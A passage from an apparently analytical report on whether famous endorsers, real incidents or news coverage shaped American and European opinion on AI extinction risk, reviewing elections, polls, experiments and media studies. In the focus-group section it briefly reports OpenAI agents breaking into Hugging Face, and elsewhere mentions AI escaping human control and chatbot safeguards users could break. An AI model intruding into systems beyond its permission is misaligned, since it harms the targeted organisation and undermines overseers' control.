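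In November a candidate's party mattered far more than who backed them. Democrats won both houses of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. By Gage's account, the Democrats Public First supported won, including Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and took Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco. The Republicans it supported mostly lost, although the same network had chosen them for similar reasons. Leading the Future backed a Republican in each of the three competitive races Gage identifies and lost all three. In the largest, the South Carolina Senate race, the Democratic candidate had nicknamed Darline Graham "Data Center Darline", and Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her.

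The race for Florida's 25th district was the most direct test of whether party mattered more to voters than AI policy. Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won. Singer would probably have done better if voters there had cared more about AI regulation than about party and had known who was paying for the advertisements.

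All ten candidates targeted by two populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, lost, but nine of them were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. The groups' separate totals add up to 11 because both targeted the Ohio senator Jon Husted. Gage warns that the effect of their spending is hard to separate from that of the national swing against Republicans. The win rates of the two larger networks, Leading the Future and Public First, are also hard to compare. During the primaries, Irwin observed in *What the first AI elections tell us* that Leading the Future was backing near-certain winners, while Public First was spending where it might change the result.

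Analysts disagreed about how much AI had affected the midterm results. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought anger over data centres had helped Democrats win. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, cites an analysis showing that Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

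Hashim's reading fits the Florida result better. Voters can sincerely call an issue important and still choose the party they would have chosen anyway. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres. People oppose data centres because of electricity bills, water use and noise, so their opposition doesn't imply a view on whether AI could cause extinction.

Hashim did expect the election to change the law. He predicted that Congress would pass a bill early in 2027 requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and thought that Trump, who hates losing, might sign it. Some Republicans were already urging their party to compete for the issue. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, published two days after the vote, Spicer (2026) advised them to turn the September accord into law before the next presidential election. Spicer, who was Trump's first press secretary,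 was asking Republicans to legislate against dangers that Trump had called a hoax seven weeks earlier.

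## The view that events matter more than speakers, and the experiments that test it

People who think the endorsers mattered little argue that the public judges AI by what happens at work, at home and in the news. Many voters who opposed data centres in the 2026 midterms, for example, were worried about their electricity bills, which they knew about without a celebrity's warning.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of what people in several countries want from AI rules, compares AI to nuclear energy, where prominent events have strongly affected opinions on regulation. Germany, for example, decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. But this is an analogy, and AI has not yet had an accident on that scale.

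Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) examined search-engine queries in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Search figures are weak evidence, because someone who has read about the extinction statement in a newspaper doesn't need to look it up. The public also learned of the suicides partly from bereaved parents, who are persuasive speakers themselves.

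The paper explains the pattern with psychology. People push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with information that relates to their own lives. They also judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Any parent can imagine losing a child more easily than an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through. The 1983 television film *The Day After* is a possible counterexample, because it alarmed viewers about a nuclear war that had never happened. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers had learned about Hiroshima at school, and that many people then alive remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, one serious AI incident might make people take the warnings more seriously than any number of signatures would.

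### Same words, different name

A randomised comparison can measure how much a speaker's name affects agreement with a claim. Suppose researchers show 2,000 people a sentence saying that AI could cause human extinction, and tell a random half of them that Hinton said it. If 50 per cent of that half agree, compared with 45 per cent of the others, Hinton's name raised agreement by 5 percentage points. Because the halves were chosen at random, they should be similar in age, party and what they had already read about AI. If the researchers had also changed the wording of the sentence, they could not tell whether the name or the new wording caused the difference.

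Most research on AI messages does not meet this standard. Some researchers changed the speaker and the words together, and others named no speaker.

### Executives' warnings and a real incident

The closest test of whether events matter more than speakers came from focus groups in the summer of 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, one in late July and one in August, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to record their reactions from moment to moment as they listen to a script. The aim was to find a script that would build support for safety rules.

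In July, participants heard a script that gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies that build AI, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the writers replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. The new script worked with both groups. Participants who had considered the July script fearmongering were now hearing about something that had already happened, and many were horrified.

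This supports the events view, but the two rounds differed in more than the speaker. The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had not persuaded users because they did not think it applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Focus groups are small, and participants can influence each other. Engagious summarised their reactions without giving scores, so readers cannot tell how large the improvement was.

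The rewrite also replaced a prediction with a fact. Conservatives may have distrusted the three executives, or they may have doubted any prediction of catastrophe, whoever made it. A script with the same prediction from a general or a pastor would have helped distinguish these explanations. Naming the executives together was also a problem because Musk had helped elect Trump, so his name might have reassured conservatives while Altman's or Amodei's put them off.

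Most of the August participants had not heard of the incident until the script described it, even though it had been in the news for weeks. This is a problem for the view that events shape opinion on their own, because someone had to tell these participants about the incident, though not necessarily someone famous.

The focus groups also suggest that campaigners may not need to persuade people that AI could cause a catastrophe. In July, participants supported all six policies that Engagious tested, including a "kill switch" and mandatory reports of worrying incidents, whether or not they feared a future disaster.

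### A scientist, a journalist and a senator

One experiment kept the words the same and found that the speaker hardly mattered. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, IZA institute, Bonn, 2025), 2,142 Americans read either a short text about AI and the environment or nothing. Some texts described how AI could save energy, and others how much electricity it uses. Half of each kind came from a scientist and half from a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The table shows how far each version moved the average rating, compared with people who read nothing.

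| | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| **Text about saving energy** | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| **Text about using energy** | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the text moved the rating by about 50 points, while changing the messenger moved it by 2 points at most. The researchers also asked about regulation, subsidies, future use of AI and household appliances, and the messenger made a statistically significant difference to only one answer, a preference for fridges with AI features. With so many comparisons, chance could easily produce one such result. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on home heating, in which the content of a message mattered but not the type of messenger.

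However, the contrast between the messengers was weak. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had scientific authority. Neither messenger was famous, belonged to a party or stood to make money. Most readers can also picture a building that uses a lot of electricity, but they have much less to go on in judging whether a future machine might escape human control, so they may rely more on who is speaking about that risk.

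A well-known politician's name had a clearer effect. For *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026), the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults in June 2026 about a plan to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Only a randomly chosen group was told that the plan came from Bernie Sanders. Support was 69 per cent without his name and 64 per cent with it. Among Republicans, it fell from 59 to 48 per cent.

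Those figures are imprecise. If about a third of the sample were Republicans, some 280 of them saw each version, so the 11-point fall has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 10 points. The fall is probably real, but it could be anywhere from negligible to 20 points. The 5-point fall in the whole sample is about as large as its margin of error. Still, if Sanders' name attracted any Democrats, they were too few to make up for the Republicans it repelled. Most Democrats already liked the plan, so his name had few left to attract.

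Verasight tested support for a plan about who should own AI companies, which people could support without thinking AI dangerous. The experiment is still a clean test of a famous name on an AI question, and the name affected support in one party. Nearly half of Republicans supported the plan even when they knew it came from a socialist.

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, designed an experiment that comes closer to what is needed. In a survey of a representative sample of Americans, they randomly varied the content and source of messages about AI, then measured support for regulation. Their abstract gives no results. The messages covered racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, so even a large effect of the source might not apply to messages about extinction.

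### When the speaker and the words change together

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, showed people articles and videos about AI risk and measured how much each one increased their awareness of it. Even short items increased awareness, and a CNN clip featuring Hawking was especially effective.

The experiments cannot isolate the effect of Hawking's name, because the items differed in wording, format and guests. Hawking, who had a reputation for genius and no obvious party, may have contributed to the clip's effect, but most of the clip is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who has written a book on the dangers of AI. Barrat may be a good speaker, or video may work better than text. A CNBC article that was mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects, and both items mentioned Musk.

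In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) tested quotations from five prominent people on almost 6,200 respondents for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative American think tank that favours AI regulation. Sixty per cent of voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment". Forty-four per cent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man", and 38 per cent with Altman that faster scientific progress would greatly improve life. Thirty-two per cent agreed with Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing civilisation has created and that developing it is a moral obligation, while 31 per cent disagreed.

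Toscano and Stone removed the speakers' names from statements on AI by the pope and a venture capitalist so that respondents would judge only the words. Respondents who agreed with the pope did not know the words were his, so the results don't show that Americans trust him more than the venture capitalist on AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, the summary that accompanied the results, encourages that reading by presenting them as a contest between the two men.

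Adding the names would not have isolated the effect of the speakers, because each man said something different. The pope asked for justice and "a genuine reverence for life", which few people would oppose. Andreessen made several bold claims at once, so rejecting any one of them was a reason to disagree. A fair comparison would show every respondent the same sentence, attributed to the pope for some, to Andreessen for others and to no one for the rest.

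In a randomised experiment within the same survey, each respondent heard about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI, and said whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump voters strongly favoured Republicans who would regulate AI companies, and Harris voters strongly favoured Democrats who would. Here a popular idea helped the politician, which is the reverse of how endorsement is supposed to work.

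Soares, who advises speaking bluntly about extinction, has measured the effect of one of his own talks. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Kestin, a physicist at the university, questioned him and raised counterarguments. The 89 people who completed both surveys estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies went on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

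Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This suggests that a speaker can change minds, at least briefly, among people who have not already heard the arguments. But no comparison group heard the same arguments from someone else, and everyone had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some may also have felt they ought to report more worry after listening to him.

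### Whether people trust executives who warn them

Americans say in opinion polls that they have little trust in AI executives, though these polls don't measure how the executives' statements affect them. In a July 2023 survey of 1,001 voters reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll*, 82 per cent did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. Three years later, Verasight found that 9 per cent of Americans thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43 per cent thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

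Distrust seems milder in other countries, though this may be because researchers asked a milder question. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of the United States and four European countries in which 42 per cent of respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did.

Yet about half of the 2,064 adults in a Politico poll said that AI leaders who warned of the danger believed their own warnings, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The poll ran from 13 to 15 September 2026, just after Amodei called for slower development and while Trump was calling the danger a hoax. The result is compatible with Verasight's finding, because people can think an executive is honestly frightened and still expect the rules he proposes to suit his company.

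People can also distrust executives without rejecting what they say. In the 2023 poll, three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, though most voters did not trust the people behind the best-publicised warnings at the time. Voters may have got the idea from someone else or from films. They may also have reasoned that if even the manufacturers are worried, the product must be dangerous. The liberals in the first Engagious round seem to have thought something like this.

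Few people would rather have a company than the government judge whether an AI model is safe. When Verasight asked respondents whom they trusted more to do this, 30 per cent chose the US government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic. Among Republicans, 38 per cent chose the government and 9 per cent chose Anthropic. Verasight reported the overall result as twice as much trust in the government, but more than half of respondents chose neither.

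*AI perceived more negatively than climate science or science in general* (2025) reports on a survey, published in *PNAS Nexus*, in which Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, though their views of AI scientists were less divided by party. When Hinton warned about AI, he may therefore have started with less goodwill than a climate scientist would, but also with less hostility from Republicans.

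### What moves people to act

If speakers matter little, a message should change opinions even when nobody famous is attached to it, and in one experiment it did. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested made-up political statements about AI and automation on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, including a control group who read no statement. The statements had no named speaker, so that nobody would mistake them for a real politician's speech. A pessimistic statement about jobs and working conditions raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

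Messages about extinction also affect beliefs. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe. It did not make them less concerned about immediate harms, which counts against the complaint that executives' warnings distract the public from discrimination and deepfakes. The warnings could still distract politicians, who have less time than the public and are lobbied more.

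Getting people to act is harder. In the control group of Battiston and colleagues' experiment, 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition on AI, and the optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness by about 3 points. Across the whole experiment, almost 43 per cent said they intended to sign, but only about 3 per cent of participants signed when the researchers gave them a link to the real petition. Any study that asks people whether they would act on AI risk probably overstates how many will.

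Extinction came last in two tests that compared it with other dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. This method, maximum difference scaling, prevents people from calling everything important. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did poorly.

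The abstract's claim that existential risk was the worst theme "across all demographics" is slightly overstated. It was worst or second worst for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method also measures each message's appeal relative to the others, not how persuasive it is on its own. The extinction messages could therefore have persuaded many people even if they appealed less than messages about their jobs.

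Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, reached a similar result in March 2026 with a stronger design. Its preregistered randomised trial measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different harms from AI after reading about them. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so some of their willingness was genuine.

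The tests differ on which theme works best. Jobs ranked first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. The American test had no environmental theme, and including one might have changed the order. Extinction came last in both countries, and because the tests used different methods, that result is more convincing than either ranking alone.

Behaviour outside surveys supports the same conclusion. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London, in what the organisers called the largest protest specifically about AI safety. SmarterArticles contrasts this turnout with the majorities who tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity. In the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against one proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison is unfair because signing is much easier than marching, but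 the petition did stop the data centre.

These results don't show that famous endorsers failed, because the tests measured what moves the public, while the extinction statement's organisers also wanted to reach researchers and officials. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports systematic differences between elite and ordinary respondents. A minister who hears from Hinton may act on his warning, even if a voter would rather hear about jobs. The low score for extinction may also be a reason to use famous speakers, since having a speaker people will listen to matters more when they avoid the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues point to research since the 1940s which found that voters were influenced mainly by opinion leaders in their own communities. By that reasoning, a union representative or a trusted YouTuber would influence voters more than a celebrity from outside their community.

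### The missing test

Researchers have tested the influence of very few of the people who made AI risk famous. Musk, Altman and Amodei appeared together in one script, and Hawking shared a video with Barrat, so their individual effects can't be separated. Soares spoke to an audience that had come to hear him. Researchers properly randomised Sanders' name, but on a question about company stock. Nobody seems to have randomised the names of Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, Prince Harry or the online creators, or to have shown people a warning attributed to the pope by name.

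Researchers could run such a test with the one-sentence extinction statement that Hinton, Altman and hundreds of others signed. They could show everyone the same text and truthfully name a different signer to each group. They could also use the superintelligence statement to compare Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. One group would see no name. To compare speakers with events, half of each group would first read a short account of a real AI incident. The researchers would record each person's party beforehand, offer a real petition afterwards, and repeat the questions a month later to see whether any effect had lasted.

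The test would need to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups at the usual level of significance, researchers need about 15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² people in each group, where *p* is the share who agree. If half agree and a name changes that share by 5 percentage points, each group needs about 1,570 people. Six versions would take roughly 9,400 people, fewer than Battiston and colleagues recruited. Detecting a 5-point difference between a name's effects on Democrats and Republicans would take about four times as many people.

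A small effect would still be hard to interpret for the most famous signers. Many Americans already know that Musk thinks AI is dangerous, so hearing it again in a survey may not change their minds, even if his warnings did years ago. Researchers could avoid this problem by including signers whose views on AI few people know, such as the retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who signed the superintelligence statement.

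## Whose voices the news carried

Most people hear a warning about AI only if a journalist reports it, whereas participants in an experiment read whatever warning the researchers give them. Journalists also choose whom to quote and whose name to put first. If they favored famous people, news about AI since 2014 should be full of warnings of catastrophe from people like Musk, Hawking and Altman.

Researchers can check this with a content analysis, which turns many articles into figures they can compare. They choose a sample, such as every article about AI in six newspapers over eight months, and write rules for sorting the articles, or the people in them, into categories. This sorting is called coding. Two people may read the same article differently, so a second coder repeats part of the work as a check. One common measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 if the coders always agree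 and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8.

The results also depend on whether the researchers count quotations or the people quoted. Suppose ten articles each quote Altman once and a different professor once. Industry then accounts for half of the quotations but only one of the 11 people. Two studies can therefore report very different shares for industry without contradicting each other.

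### Running shoes and brain preservation

The usual baseline for Britain is *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. Brennen, Nielsen and their colleague Philip Howard analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* gives examples ranging from running shoes to brain preservation.

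Industry supplied 33 per cent of the unique sources, and academia 17 per cent. IBTimes UK later reported the 33 per cent as a share of articles rather than of sources. It added that the industry voices were mostly chief executives and other senior executives, and that industry voices appeared about six times as often as people from government. British readers were therefore used to hearing about AI from company chiefs before ChatGPT, though usually because a company had something to announce.

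Many of the academics in the news had company ties too. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* searched 114 major outlets up to September 2019 for the names of the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. Specialists with an industry affiliation made up 16 per cent of the group but received 64.8 per cent of the mentions. In each country the ten most mentioned scholars received at least 70 per cent of mentions, while more than half of the group did not appear at all. The researchers found no relation between how often other academics cited a scholar and how often the news mentioned them.

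Company press offices may explain part of this. But companies were also hiring the best-known academics, so some may have been famous before they joined. Journalists told the researchers that they were short of time and returned to people who had already given them a good quote, and some admitted to reusing quotes from other outlets. One said reporters tend to stick with anyone who has "a plausible manner and speaks well". These habits favor people who are already well known, regardless of their views on extinction risk.

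Other accounts of the same years give a much larger part to famous people who warned of catastrophe. In December 2014 an article for the World Economic Forum said that Musk's and Hawking's comments, along with Bostrom's book, had the media "buzzing". Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, analysed Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 and found that people mostly associated AI risk with existential risk, an association that became popular after the last quarter of 2014. They attributed the change to public statements by experts, since no disaster had occurred.

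In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) traces how prestigious commentators with questionable knowledge of AI presented it as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos names Hawking and Musk among them and argues that they influenced policy debates.

These accounts are compatible with the Reuters Institute's figures. Famous people could have supplied most of what the public heard about AI's dangers even if those dangers were a small part of what it heard about AI overall.

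### Before and after ChatGPT

The launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 changed the amount and tone of AI coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published from six months before the launch to six months after. Software labelled each sentence about AI with the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and warnings became three times as common relative to other labels.

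Meanwhile the sites went from an average of 132 articles a month to 842, and about 7.6 times as many articles with language about danger appeared each month. Most of that increase came from the extra coverage, which alone would have produced 6.4 times as many.

The researchers also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from sentences about fraud and other misuse of the new tools. Vague or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, to about 30 per cent, and some of these may have been about extinction.

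Leaders also became more prominent, but the software identified them by words such as "CEO", so this finding covers politicians as well as executives and does not show what any of them said. The study cannot separate the effect of the pause letter from that of GPT-4, because both came out in the second period. The extinction statement came out only a day before the sample ended.

*Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, comes closest to measuring coverage before and after the letter. It examined 905 articles about text-generating AI in ten German newspapers and magazines from November 2022 to April 2024. At first these publications mostly quoted people who used the technology or were affected by it, for example in their jobs. In April 2023, the month after the letter, such people made up only 15 per cent of the 131 speakers, while people with experience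 of building AI made up 35 per cent and people who offered ethical judgements 18 per cent.

Lüders and her co-authors suggest that the letter made journalists treat ChatGPT as a possible danger that needed expert assessment rather than as a handy tool. But GPT-4 was also new that month, and Italy's data protection authority had just blocked ChatGPT, which gave European journalists another reason to call experts. The change did not last. The two coders' agreement on the type of expertise was below the usual standard, so the monthly figures are tentative.

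### Two-thirds in New York, a third in Germany

Over the whole period, the German publications quoted businesspeople and scientists almost equally often. Of the 1,247 speakers whom Lüders and colleagues identified, 30.1 per cent came from business, 29.8 per cent from science and 11.9 per cent from politics. Musk, who appeared 33 times, and Altman, who appeared 32, were among the few people who appeared repeatedly, but each accounted for less than 3 per cent of the total.

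The *New York Times* relied much more on industry sources. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67 per cent of the people quoted in a sample of the paper's AI articles from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. People from civil society groups made up only 3.5 per cent of those mentioned.

One newspaper over three months is a small basis for a claim about American news, and Barakat does not give the number of articles. But the difference from Germany is large, and it is probably due in part to the two countries' industries. The companies that make the leading models are American, so the *Times* covers their products, lawsuits and boardroom disputes as business news. A reporter in Stuttgart who has to explain a chatbot can reach a professor at a local university more easily than an executive at OpenAI. The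 German researchers also counted only people who said something about language models, which would leave out an executive who discussed only his company's profits.

Although scientists made up a large share of the speakers in German coverage, readers did not often hear how the technology worked. Of the 730 speakers whose type of expertise Lüders and colleagues could classify, 41 per cent had practical experience of developing AI, and most of these worked for AI or software companies. Only 20 per cent had studied how AI works or what its limits are. Another 25 per cent offered moral judgements, including the novelist John Grisham, whom the coders recorded three times.

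### How much of it was about extinction

Most news about AI harms concerned harms other than existential risk. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise the harms in each article and sort them into categories. They defined existential risk broadly, to include human extinction, loss of control over AI systems and AI whose goals conflict with human interests.

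Such risks appeared in about 1,180 articles, which is 7.24 per cent of the 16,312 that reported any harm and less than 3 per cent of the full sample. Of the articles on harm, about a quarter mentioned economic harms, about 13 per cent mentioned privacy, about 13 per cent mentioned discrimination, and under 2 per cent mentioned environmental damage.

The model made mistakes, but probably not enough to change the overall findings. When the researchers checked it against their own coding, it found at least 70 per cent of the cases in each category they reported. If it missed three in ten mentions of existential risk and added no false ones, the true share would be about 10 per cent. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, and this is a more serious weakness. Newspapers with paying subscribers may have covered the extinction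 statement more thoroughly than free sites did.

Allaham and colleagues concluded that journalists were more interested in harms already happening than in what public figures said about superintelligence. Extinction accounted for only 7 per cent of the coverage, so it is unlikely to have crowded out other harms. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, the topic did not distract readers from them either.

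The newest study suggests another reason not to attribute the gloomy tone of American coverage to the endorsers. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to extract the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. North American articles were the most likely to carry a lesson about caution, but North American news was also more negative in general. The models rated 33 per cent of its AI articles as negative, compared with 41 per cent of its articles on other subjects. In the other regions, they rated 13 to 15 per cent of AI articles as negative.

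North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the other articles to carry a cautionary moral. The gap fell to 5 points once Piper and Pearman controlled for each article's negativity. Most of the gap was therefore associated with a negative style of reporting that North American journalists also used for other subjects. The remaining 5 points could reflect the endorsers' warnings, or tougher reporting on companies based there. The study cannot show how much of the caution concerned extinction, because its cautionary category also covers ethics, regulation and responsibility.

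### What left and right outlets worried about

In 2018, British outlets already covered AI differently depending on their politics. Brennen and Nielsen found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, such as automation, investment and national security, while left-leaning outlets stressed ethics, including discrimination and privacy. Five years later, a study of British headlines about ChatGPT and AI found no strong evidence of polarisation, but two papers can run similar headlines on quite different articles.

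In the 27-country sample, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of their articles on AI harms, compared with 6.8 per cent for left-wing outlets. This is some evidence against the view that conservative media saw extinction as a left-wing worry from the start. But these figures only count mentions, so an article that ridicules Hinton's fears would count the same as one that shares them.

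The same three researchers looked more closely at American outlets in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which compares coverage in six countries over the same period. They used Media Bias Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, to classify each outlet's politics. The table gives the percentage of each side's articles on AI harms that mentioned each of four kinds of harm. An article could mention more than one.

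| | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| **Economic, social and environmental harm** | 36.7 | 25.7 |
| **Malicious use** | 36.2 | 43.1 |
| **Discrimination and toxic content** | 24.9 | 36.1 |
| **Misinformation** | 21.6 | 20.8 |

The right-wing percentages are based on only about 460 articles, and similar percentages for left and right can reflect opposite fears. In the malicious use category, right-wing outlets worried that the government would "make AI woke" and suppress conservative opinions, while left-wing outlets worried that AI would help conspiracy theorists spread false claims about voter fraud. In the discrimination category, right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against black applicants and a pregnant woman whom police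 wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

The researchers placed extinction in a fifth category, the safety and failures of AI systems, where they found that right-wing and left-wing outlets covered different subjects but did not use politicised language. Right-wing outlets concentrated on systems that might escape human control or "annihilate" humankind, and left-wing outlets on systems that did not work well enough, such as a chatbot with safeguards that users could easily break. The researchers gave examples of this contrast but did not count it, so it is less certain than the figures in the table. American journalists had politicised several AI harms by October 2024, but extinction does not seem to have been one of them. Trump's return to office and his attacks on the idea of extinction from AI came later.

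### Did executives supply the doom story?

Critics of the AI companies say that executives spread fear of extinction as marketing, and Bristow and colleagues add that media companies also profit from the subject. If so, executives should dominate the coverage and extinction should be one of its main themes. Executives did dominate coverage in the *New York Times* and, to a lesser degree, Britain's 2018 coverage, but extinction was not a main theme anywhere that researchers have measured it.

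The counts fit better with the view that executives mostly supplied product news. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, who also worked on the 2018 study, cites a Canadian report in which researchers found AI coverage optimistic and short of critical voices. He also cites a review of 30 studies that found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Most of this research predates ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about the years when the heads of AI laboratories signed warnings. Nielsen acknowledges that some articles are sensational and mentions Weiss-Blatt's work on what she calls the "AI panic". She has documented real examples, but a collection of alarming articles cannot show how common they are.

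Only one of these studies links the type of speaker to the type of risk, and in it the pieces centred on long-term or existential risk were written mostly by academics. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read 74 opinion pieces about AI that leading Swedish newspapers published up to October 2023. Eleven focused on long-term or existential risk. Academics wrote eight of these, academics and businesspeople co-wrote two, and someone from industry wrote one. Politicians wrote 14 pieces on AI, and charities and campaign groups wrote ten, but none of these was about long-term risk.

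The Swedish academics who warned of catastrophe were also few. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces, and none of the computer scientists wrote any. Sweden may be unusual, because Tegmark, whose institute organised the pause letter, sometimes appears in its media as an expert. Executives could also feature more in news reports than in these opinion pieces, because opinion writers choose their own subject, whereas a reporter might ask an executive about extinction.

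A small share of coverage can also have a large effect if it comes all at once. Hundreds of outlets may report an extinction warning on the same day, and a minister may remember it longer than a year of articles about new phones. The 27-country study averages nearly three years of news, so a burst of coverage in spring 2023 would barely show in its results.

Counting quotations also misses how an article presents the people in it. A count gives Musk, whom Fortune put in its first sentence about the pause letter, the same weight as a signer named further down. Barakat noticed that the *Times* called people from technology companies "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". She also found that the newspaper usually cast people from universities and charities as sceptics, whatever they had said. Two articles could quote the same people but present an executive differently,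 one as a brave whistleblower and the other as a salesman.

Counts of names are an even cruder measure, because they can include figures who have no opinions. *Dream machine* (2026), a study of AI and the creative industries, ranks public figures by the number of articles that mention them. Altman comes first with 32, and Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated actress, is second with 30.

To find out whether executives supplied the doom story, researchers would have to record who is speaking in each quotation, whether the subject is extinction, and whether the journalist treats the claim as credible. For the pause letter, they could compare articles from the two weeks between GPT-4's release and the first reports of the letter with articles from the two weeks after. They would also have to examine newer coverage in the same way, because the large studies of AI harms and morals stop in September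 or October 2024. Those studies cannot show whom journalists quoted about the superintelligence statement, or how conservative outlets wrote about extinction after Trump called it a hoax.

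## Whether Americans have divided by party over AI risk

The large studies of news coverage stop in 2024, but pollsters kept asking Americans about AI after that, sometimes within days of Trump's "hoax" posts in September 2026. If endorsers and their opponents made AI risk a partisan issue, Democrats and Republicans should now answer questions about the danger differently, and the gap between them should have grown as politicians took sides.

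Few pollsters ask directly about catastrophe. They more often ask whether AI is developing too fast, whether the government regulates it enough, whether people trust AI companies, or how well Trump is handling the issue. A Democrat who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy may still say that Trump handles AI badly because she disapproves of him in general. Her answer widens the partisan gap on that question even though she isn't worried about superintelligence. The table below therefore groups the polls by subject.

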